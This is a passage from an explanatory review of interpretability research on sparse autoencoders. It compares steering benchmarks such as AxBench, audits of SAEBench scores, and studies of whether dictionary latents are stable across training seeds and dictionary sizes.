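Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each pair. They write that AxBench used one value for all latents, but this appears to be a mistake. According to the AxBench paper, the team tried a range of strengths on five instructions for each concept and method, kept the one with the best score and tested it on five other instructions. Arad and colleagues followed the same design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran the benchmark's official code for *From Input to Output*, also describe a choice based on five instructions.

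A test that steered every latent at the same strength would have missed many effects. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 latents related to refusal in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, then measured the smallest strength at which each one raised the model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Of these, 23 needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10, while the other 12 never reached the target. A common strength of 3 would have been enough for only 62 of them. Raising the strength for all of them would not have solved the problem, because too much steering makes the model repeat itself.

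The real difference between the two studies is smaller. AxBench chose each strength using five responses, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 at a time and tested the choice on five others, repeating this with different splits. An average of five ratings has a random error about 1.7 times as large as an average of 15, so AxBench must have chosen the wrong strength more often. But this probably explains little of the gap between their results. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the results largely agreed with AxBench's. If they chose the strengths for those latents as carefully as for their own, the gap must come mainly from the latents and the labels.

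The rule for choosing a steering strength can also matter. Arad and colleagues picked the strength with the best ratio of favoured tokens to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. On Gemma 2 2B, Liu, Li and colleagues found that this rule gave an average score of 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's rule on the same generated texts. AxBench's rule has an advantage because it uses the same judge that gives the final score. Arad and colleagues' rule also sometimes picked very high strengths, and scores in this small model fell once the strength exceeded 2.

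### From a given concept to the best-matched latents

The table sets out the main differences between the three studies.

| | *AxBench* | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Layers | 10 and 20 (2B), 20 and 31 (9B) | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Source of labels | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Stack Exchange tags |
| Choice of latents | The latent with the label, or the best detector of the concept | AxBench's latents with high output scores | The 50 best pairs of latent and tag in each forum |
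| Choice of strength | For each concept, by the judge's score on 5 instructions | For each concept, by favoured tokens and perplexity on 5 instructions | For each pair, by the judge's score on 15 instructions |
| Baselines | All tested on the same concepts | Copied from AxBench | Prompting tested again, the other methods copied from AxBench |

The row on the choice of latents shows that the tests answer different questions. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it. If the dictionary has no good latent for that concept, the method gets a low score, which is the right result for someone who needs that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and all the tags, find the pairs that fit best, and test whether those steer, so their average excludes tags that fit no latent. Arad and colleagues take a middle course, starting with AxBench's concepts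 but dropping those whose latents have little effect on the output.

The latents in a single dictionary could steer badly on average even if the best of them steer about as well as fine-tuning. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 500 concepts have a latent that scores 0.6 and the other 400 have one that scores 0.05. The average over all 500 is 0.16, about what AxBench found, and the average over the best 100 is 0.6, about the level of LoRA.

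Someone choosing a tool for controlling a model needs the answer to AxBench's question, because the task determines the concept. The later question is more useful for checking explanations, since it asks whether a latent that closely tracks a topic also makes the model write about it. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and argue that successful steering confirms what they call the "ground truth" label. That claim is too strong, because steering shows what the direction does when amplified, which may differ from its role in ordinary text.

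### What all three studies support

Prompting scored highest in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen think it will be hard to match because developers trained the model to follow prompts, and they describe steering as "controlled damage". Their results fit that description, since their latents nearly matched prompting at introducing the concept but scored further below it overall.

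All three studies also found that a published label is not enough to choose a latent for steering. Random latents with Neuronpedia labels did poorly in AxBench and again in the 2026 study. They did better under Arad and colleagues' scoring, but still scored less than half as high as prompting. But both later studies found groups of latents that steered much better than average, so AxBench's 0.165 is a poor estimate for a carefully selected latent.

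These results do not establish that selected latents steer better than difference in means or fine-tuning. Both later studies compared latents with scores that AxBench had obtained on other sets of concepts, and in one case with another judge. An experiment that tests all the methods on the same concepts with the same judge would be easy to run for the Stack Exchange tags, because the tagged posts already provide the labelled examples that difference in means and fine-tuning need. It should also include another model, since Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public dictionaries.

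### Later work on choosing latents

The output score has not transferred well to the smaller Gemma model. Liu, Li and colleagues applied it to the 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found no gain. They varied the share of concepts kept and averaged the scores across all levels, which shows the drawback of a strict filter. By this measure, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The study differed from that of Arad and colleagues in model size, judge, instructions and rule for choosing strengths, so it does not refute the result on the 9B model. But it compared the filters on identical texts, so those differences do not explain the missing gain within the study.

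The same team got better results by describing both what activates a latent and what amplifying it promotes. An AI agent tests both and revises its descriptions until they fit. A language model then uses the descriptions to judge whether the latent is likely to steer towards the labelled concept. Filtering latents this way scored 23% higher than not filtering, but the unfiltered score was only 0.140. In a separate sample of 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 71% promoted something other than what activated them. One latent is active on currency terms but promotes words such as "Somalia" and "Mexican". A judge looking for currency in the steered text would give it a low score, even though the latent has a consistent effect. Many of AxBench's latents may have failed for this reason.

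Khan and colleagues found that a latent whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary tends to need less steering strength. Among latents that reached the target, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Crowding can be calculated from the dictionary without running the model, but it can only rank latents, not predict the strength each one needs. Their explanation for the correlation is that amplifying a crowded latent also pushes the model along its neighbours' directions. If so, some latents are easy to steer with because they are less specific. The team has not yet measured the side effects.

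Choosing latents by their measured or estimated effect has also worked well, as in the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose sets of latents in four models, two of them from the Gemma 2 family. When they ablated these sets on new prompts, the average effects were larger than for sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. They measured the probability of a particular answer, so the result does not show whether steering with such latents would produce fluent text.

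All three studies in the original dispute steered with one latent at a time, which may put dictionaries at a disadvantage if they split a concept among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined many latents to make Gemma 2 2B change the sentiment of its text, avoid toxic language or resolve conflicts between a passage and its own knowledge. The usual method selects the latents whose activity differs most between good and bad examples. When the researchers kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. Adding latents with directions similar to the top ones raised success rates by between 0.02 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task and the original selection method.

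Even without these additions, the best of four methods for selecting latents beat difference in means on sentiment (50.0% against 42.5%) and toxicity (73.8% against 70.8%), and roughly matched it on conflicts (59.8% against 60.3%). This reverses AxBench's ranking, although picking the best of four methods after seeing the results favours the latents a little. Latent selection and difference in means also used the same labelled examples here, unlike in AxBench's main comparison. The researchers did not test prompting.

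## Whether benchmark scores rank sparse autoencoders reliably

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared new sparse autoencoder designs with old ones by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. But an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent, which would reconstruct it perfectly with only one latent active but explain nothing. In March 2025, a team led by Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published a broader comparison, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the same data and scored them in eight ways. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAEBench "now the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation".

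Three of the eight scores are already familiar: how well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations, detection scores for labels, and RAVEL. The unlearning score tests whether fixing some latents at negative values makes a model forget dangerous biology but not other subjects. The other four are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and absorption.

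### Probing and ablation scores

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept specified in advance. The benchmark uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a text's language or the profession in a biography. For each task, it averages every latent over the tokens of a text, then selects k latents and fits a classifier to them as the 113-dataset study did. The benchmark uses 4,000 texts per task for training and 1,000 for measuring accuracy. The main results use k = 1.

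Spurious correlation removal automates the biography experiment described earlier, in which a classifier meant to recognise professions relied on gender. The benchmark trains a separate probe to detect gender, calculates how much each latent contributes to that probe and zeroes the N latents that contribute most. It then retests the biased classifier on the balanced data.

The contribution of latent i is (dᵢ · p)(a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ), where dᵢ is the latent's direction, p is the gender probe's direction, and a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the latent's average values for the two genders. The score is

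SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the ablation has recovered half the lost accuracy and the score is 0.5.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced this score in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They used a language model to screen the latents for relevance, which people had done in the original experiment. Scores with and without the screening had a correlation of 0.81, so the benchmark omits this step. The benchmark therefore tests whether a few latents hold the information about gender, but not whether anyone could recognise those latents.

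Targeted probe perturbation doesn't need a biased dataset. It uses one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Let Dᵢⱼ be the fall in accuracy of the probe for class j after ablating the N latents that matter most for class i. Then

TPP = average of Dᵢᵢ − average of Dᵢⱼ for j ≠ i

If ablating each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the other probes by 5, the score is 0.15. A high score means that different latents represent different professions.

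### Absorption

The fourth score measures a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages, as in the earlier example of a "sport" latent that switches off for baseball. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented this fault using the first letters of words. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word, and a latent for "short" was active instead.

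The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. However, it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the letter information for that word.

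"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. Someone who used the "starts with S" latent as a detector would miss some words that start with S, with no warning of which ones.

The benchmark measures how much of a letter's direction in a given word comes from the wrong latents. If the letter's main latents contribute m and the others contribute b, the word's absorption score is b/(b + m). For "short", m is 0, so the score is 1.

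### The Matryoshka result

The benchmark's best-known finding concerns Matryoshka autoencoders. These must reconstruct activations not only with the full dictionary, as ordinary autoencoders do, but also with smaller dictionaries nested inside it, such as the first 2,048 and the first 8,192 of 32,768 latents. This should discourage absorption. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it can represent the first letter of "short" only by keeping the "starts with S" latent active.

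Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK ones at the same sparsity, so someone choosing by reconstruction would have rejected them. Yet among the largest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 40 to 200 active latents, they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. They were also the only design that generally got better at separating concepts as dictionaries grew.

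The advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents, and for spurious correlation removal it did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Rankings could also depend on how well the team had trained each design. *SAEBench*'s first release, in December 2024, reported less absorption in the original ReLU design than in newer ones. After the team improved its training method, ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption. The team thinks the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

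### Scoring one dictionary five times

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, audits the benchmark. Chanin is one of the benchmark's fifteen authors and had worked on its absorption score. The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, the two ablation scores and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, which was added after the benchmark was published, uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

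The simplest test was to score one Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents five times with different random seeds. The dictionary stayed the same, so any variation came from the scoring. If a researcher scores two dictionaries once each, the difference between their scores must exceed about 3.93s to be significant at the 5% level, where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The factor of 3.93 is √2, which accounts for the noise in both scores, times 2.78, the t-test threshold when s is estimated from five runs.

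| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
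| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is then about 0.04, which is larger than the average score, so a single run could not distinguish this dictionary from a useless one that scored zero.

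RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but when one rose the other fell, so the overall score, which is their average, barely changed.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. Probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score rose as training continued, but the two ablation scores often fell. With 50 or more latents ablated, targeted probe perturbation fell in all four dictionaries. Spurious correlation removal fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries even with only 10 latents ablated. In one of them, the score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 between the first 100 million tokens and the end of training, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

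Chanin's finding that the scores fall during training seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that both scores rise on average. But Karvonen and colleagues trained for only about 200 million tokens, and their score for spurious correlation removal reached 85% of its final value in the first tenth of that training. Chanin measured the trends only after the first 100 million tokens, so a steep early rise followed by a slow decline would fit both studies. Chanin goes too far in concluding that the falling scores imply an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one, because in another of the audit's experiments a random dictionary scored almost exactly zero on both measures with 10 latents ablated.

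A falling score can be correct. The benchmark's developers found that absorption increases with training. If a dictionary gradually spreads gender over more and more specific latents, removing ten of them will remove less of it, and the score should fall. To tell whether the score or the dictionary is at fault, one needs to know the right answer.

### Comparison with planted features

To test the rankings, the audit used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with planted features described earlier. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents each, in five designs, built artificial versions of the probing and ablation tests, and compared the scores with how well each dictionary's directions matched the planted ones. The table gives the rank correlations, which should be high for any score that tracks quality. Its three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in the probing scores, and 10, 100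 and 500 in the ablation scores.

| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| The same, on features too rare for the dictionary | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation scores were unrelated to quality on the features a dictionary of this size should learn. The scores were more closely related to quality on rarer features, where Chanin expected no relation. That control is not strict, though, because probing also failed it on two variants of the data in which rare features were easier to detect.

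Spurious correlation removal ranked dictionaries reasonably well with 10 latents, but with 500, better dictionaries scored worse. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect dictionary Chanin included, which was made from the 4,096 most common planted features.

The fixed number of ablated latents may be part of the reason, though the audit does not test this. If a dictionary represents gender with a single latent, removing that one is enough, and removing 499 more is likely to destroy information about profession too. A worse dictionary that spreads gender over hundreds of latents may benefit from removing all 500. The benchmark's developers had reported that the differences between designs are consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, and they used 20 for their main results.

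In probing with 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, although their matches with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing score is therefore little help in telling which of two good dictionaries is better. It also hardly penalises latents that are active too often, because the classifier can set a separate threshold for each latent.

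### Choosing among similar dictionaries

Researchers usually compare variants of one design, which differ less than the designs in these tests. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants, with three random seeds each, that differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used. For each of 34 scores, the audit measured how much of the variation came from differences between variants and how much from the seed or the stage of training.

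The variant's share was clearly above chance for only seven of the 34 scores. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and probing on 113 datasets with one or five latents. For nine scores, a different variant won with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. These nine included both ablation scores with 10 latents and the original probing score with one latent.

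The count of nine is less striking than it sounds. If winners were random, three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin treats the count only as an illustration. The variants may also be almost equally good, in which case no score could reliably separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them the same way with every seed, but the benchmark was created because reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict an autoencoder's other qualities.

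### When two scores rank dictionaries differently

Different scores also disagree with each other. Suppose probing and RAVEL give these invented results for four dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Probing | Rank | RAVEL | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.79 | 2 | 0.69 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.78 | 3 | 0.72 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.77 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |

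For n dictionaries without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a dictionary's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Knowing the ranking by one score tells us nothing about the other. If B and D swapped their RAVEL scores, the sum would be 6 and ρ would be 0.4, but probing would still favour A and RAVEL would still favour C.

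In the audit, the average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even with a correlation of 0.44, two scores can disagree about which dictionary is best. Both averages are rough because each correlation compares only four dictionaries, and both exclude the noisiest scores.

The benchmark's developers intended some disagreement between scores. They chose scores for different properties and advise against combining them into one number. But versions of the same score should not contradict each other. Among the similar dictionaries, the original probing score with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with the same score using ten latents.

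A score may add little if it correlates highly with another measure. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, analysed 246 of the benchmark's dictionaries and found that the rank correlation with reconstruction quality was 0.97 for RAVEL and 0.77 for targeted probe perturbation. They argue that an edit cannot isolate a concept the dictionary has failed to capture. The benchmark's version of RAVEL also discards the reconstruction error when it edits, which makes it more dependent on good reconstruction. Automated interpretability scores correlated negatively with reconstruction quality, at −0.66.

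These figures come from dictionaries with very different numbers of active latents, and more active latents improve both reconstruction and RAVEL scores. The figures are therefore compatible with the Matryoshka result, which comes from comparing designs at similar sparsity.

### What the audit leaves standing

Chanin advises researchers to stop using the two ablation scores and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the scores tested. He attributes this reliability to the larger collection of tasks and more careful fitting of the classifiers. The artificial test of probing used neither those datasets nor that fitting procedure, so it is stronger evidence for probing in general than for this version.

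Probing also cannot detect when a dictionary's directions are completely wrong. When Chanin shuffled a dictionary's directions among its latents, the scores for probing and automated interpretability stayed the same, because they depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the two ablation scores fell almost to zero. Researchers therefore need to report probing alongside a score that uses the directions, such as RAVEL or reconstruction error.

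The audit could not compare RAVEL or automated interpretability with planted features, because RAVEL needs a language model to edit and automated interpretability needs real text to label. Both scores are repeatable and rise with training, but that doesn't show that they measure the right thing. Automated interpretability scores in this benchmark can also be high without good explanations. Each latent's test has ten random passages and four chosen because they activate it, so a judge who called every passage inactive would be right about 71% of the time. In the audit, a random dictionary scored 0.69 and a trained one 0.79.

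The audit weakens the evidence for the Matryoshka design from the two ablation scores, but not the rest. The design's lower absorption is probably the strongest remaining evidence, since the design should reduce this fault and the difference was large. However, Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring overall quality.

Chanin's co-authors on the benchmark do not appear to have published a reply, and researchers still use the disputed scores. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), from November, reports both. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) comes closer to following Chanin's advice. It uses RAVEL and probing on 113 datasets, and averages each score over five separately trained dictionaries. In one of its settings, RAVEL scores had a standard deviation of 0.009 across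 the five dictionaries, compared with 0.001 when Chanin rescored a single dictionary. With the larger standard deviation, the audit's formula implies that two designs with one trained dictionary each would have to differ by about 0.035 on RAVEL, rather than 0.004, before the gap was evidence of a difference between the designs.

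## Whether there is one right set of units to explain

Two dictionaries for the same model can get similar benchmark scores and still contain different latents. One might have a "baseball" latent, while the other has a latent for games with a bat and ball and another for American sports. All three labels might pass when researchers test them on new text and amplify each latent to see whether the model writes about the subject its label names. Yet the researchers' conclusion about whether the model has a baseball feature would depend on which dictionary they used. Even a label that accurately describes its latent describes the model only if that latent matches something the model has.

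*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that two dictionaries with similar scores can have mostly different latents. The researchers trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million to 500 million tokens, then paired the latents of each shorter run with those of the longest. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same partner. After 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK dictionary came close to the longest run on reconstruction and on probing with one latent, but shared only 2% of its latents. After 50 million tokens, the BatchTopK dictionary shared 29% and a ReLU dictionary shared 47%.

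Agreement is higher under a looser criterion. Even after 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder directions of 67% of the BatchTopK latents both matched the same latent in the other dictionary. But matched latents can have very different labels. In one ReLU pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one label is about medical topics and the other is about mathematical expressions and code. The shorter runs may not have finished learning, which would lower the agreement. However, two of the three published pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Shared starting weights would raise the agreement.

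### Training again with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. With 131,000 latents for one layer of neurons in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in several layers of three models and on two datasets. ReLU dictionaries agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

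A latent that fails to reappear in another run may still capture real structure in the model. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a clock face, in some plane of its activation space. One run might learn latents that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another might learn latents that point to 2, 6 and 10. Either set can reconstruct every position, so both runs capture the same plane. But the closest latents in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them would count as shared.

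Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar direction. On average, about 75% did, but few latents were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is much higher than the 30% in Llama, perhaps because the model and dictionary were smaller and this count ignores the encoder's directions.

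Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. The labels also differed. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. From the labels alone, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

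The evidence that unstable latents describe the same regions differently is less clear. Their directions mostly lie in a subspace with about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, and the subspace from one run fits the unstable latents of another well. But even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues at least shows that this is possible, since different runs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features planted in it.

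As a practical remedy, they also pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

### Consistency as a standard

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report how well the latents from different training runs agree, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If the same latents reappear across runs, researchers can reuse labels instead of writing new ones for every dictionary, and others can replicate the circuits they find. Consistency also matters when a company publishes latents trained on private data, because outsiders cannot check the latents against that data.

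Their measure matches directions as in the planted-feature benchmark, but it compares two learned dictionaries instead of a learned one and a true one. On language-model activations, TopK dictionaries scored about 0.80, where 1 means the two dictionaries are identical apart from order, sign and scale. More consistent dictionaries also had more similar labels. But an average of 0.80 doesn't show how many individual latents one can trust. Every matched pair could have a cosine of 0.80, or three-quarters could match almost perfectly at 0.98 while the rest have a cosine of only 0.25.

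Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose reported. Part of their evidence comes from artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK's match with the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But TopK was given the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time, and nobody knows either number for a real model.

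They also prove that TopK runs must agree under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction and enough suitable data. If a dictionary has n latents of which k are active, the proof calls for

k × C(n, k)²

samples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For the artificial test this is about 940,000, and 50,000 were enough in practice, so the requirement is stricter than it needs to be. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it can't explain the score of 0.80 on real activations.

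Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. In the earlier example of absorption, the training loss is lower for the dictionary whose "sport" latent switches off for baseball. This is true for every seed, so two runs could agree perfectly on the wrong dictionary.

### Splitting and missing latents

The latents also depend on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary might have a single latent for food, while a larger one has separate latents for potatoes, bread and cheese and perhaps none for food in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. If it continued without end, there would be no natural size at which to stop and no answer to which latents are the model's own.

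Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, but others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it had been missing some information. To test whether latents are indivisible, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions instead of on activations. Many latents were combinations of directions that resembled latents from a smaller dictionary.

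The missing latents are compatible with a single true list, because a small dictionary may contain fewer of its entries. The combinations are harder to reconcile with such a list, though they may reflect a fault in training. In the absorption example, the second dictionary has a latent for the combined direction s + b, which the method of Leask and Bussmann could split into s and b. That split would recover the model's two features, so it would not show that the model has no true features. Leask and Bussmann do not rule out a single true list, but they advise researchers either to look for it by other methods or to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

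### A theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that a single list may exist after all. They assume that a model represents each text x as

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are the directions of M basic or "atomic" features, and at most K of the strengths in z(x) are above zero. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for z(x) to be recoverable, and that texts combine the features in a rich variety of ways. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary is as economical. None can represent every text exactly with fewer than K features each, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K features for some texts.

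A real dictionary is probably much smaller than M, so the theory also has to say what a small one will learn. Let p₁ be the share of texts with the most common feature, p₂ the share with the next most common, and so on. A dictionary with m latents and nearly the best possible loss will recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

for some constant C. In other words, it recovers features that are common enough compared with everything it has no room for. The researchers illustrate why with a street where trees usually stand beside a sidewalk. Someone with a small vocabulary might invent one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word and another meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words are more economical unless the two things almost always occur together.

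The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents, and that very large dictionaries will contain both general features and their specific versions. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, typically gave an overlap of 1%, and at most 15%.

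The third prediction implies that general latents lost to splitting should return as dictionaries grow. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for texts starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". In one with 2,048 latents, it was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent covered the rest. Much larger dictionaries recovered the general feature better again. The drop disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so splitting may be due to too strict a limit on active latents and not to anything in the model.

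This is good evidence against the view that every increase in size produces a wholly new set of units. It is weaker evidence about the rare latents that make up most of a large dictionary, because the latents that persisted tended to be the common ones. The prediction that "many" latents will persist is also easy to satisfy, since the theory doesn't specify a number. The theorem about unique dictionaries doesn't cover cases like baseball, which never occurs without sport. A further theorem covers them, but it guarantees only that latents will be active on the right texts, not that their directions are unique.

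The models tested were also embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They don't write text, and the experiments didn't intervene on anything. The results therefore show that certain directions are a stable way to describe these vectors, but not that a language model uses those directions to choose its next word.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

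Another way to avoid the dependence on seeds is to use units already in the model, such as its neurons, which do not change when a dictionary is retrained. Neurons are also parts of the computation, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Researchers gave them up mainly because so many seemed polysemantic.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the latents that do reappear across seeds are copies of neurons. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds at five sizes. Transcoders imitate a layer of neurons, and researchers use them to build attribution graphs. They counted a latent as shared, or as matching a neuron, if both its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of its counterpart. The percentages in the last two columns below are calculated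 from their counts.

| Latents in each transcoder | Shared by both runs | Share of the transcoder | Shared latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

As the transcoder grew about 32-fold, the number of shared latents only doubled. This fits a growing core of recoverable features, but most of the additional latents depended on the seed. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so even the largest transcoder found only slightly more stable units than the layer already had.

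In another experiment, the researchers initialized the encoder's directions to those of neurons instead of randomly. Training reached the same loss, but the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The loss therefore does little to distinguish between two very different sets of latents.

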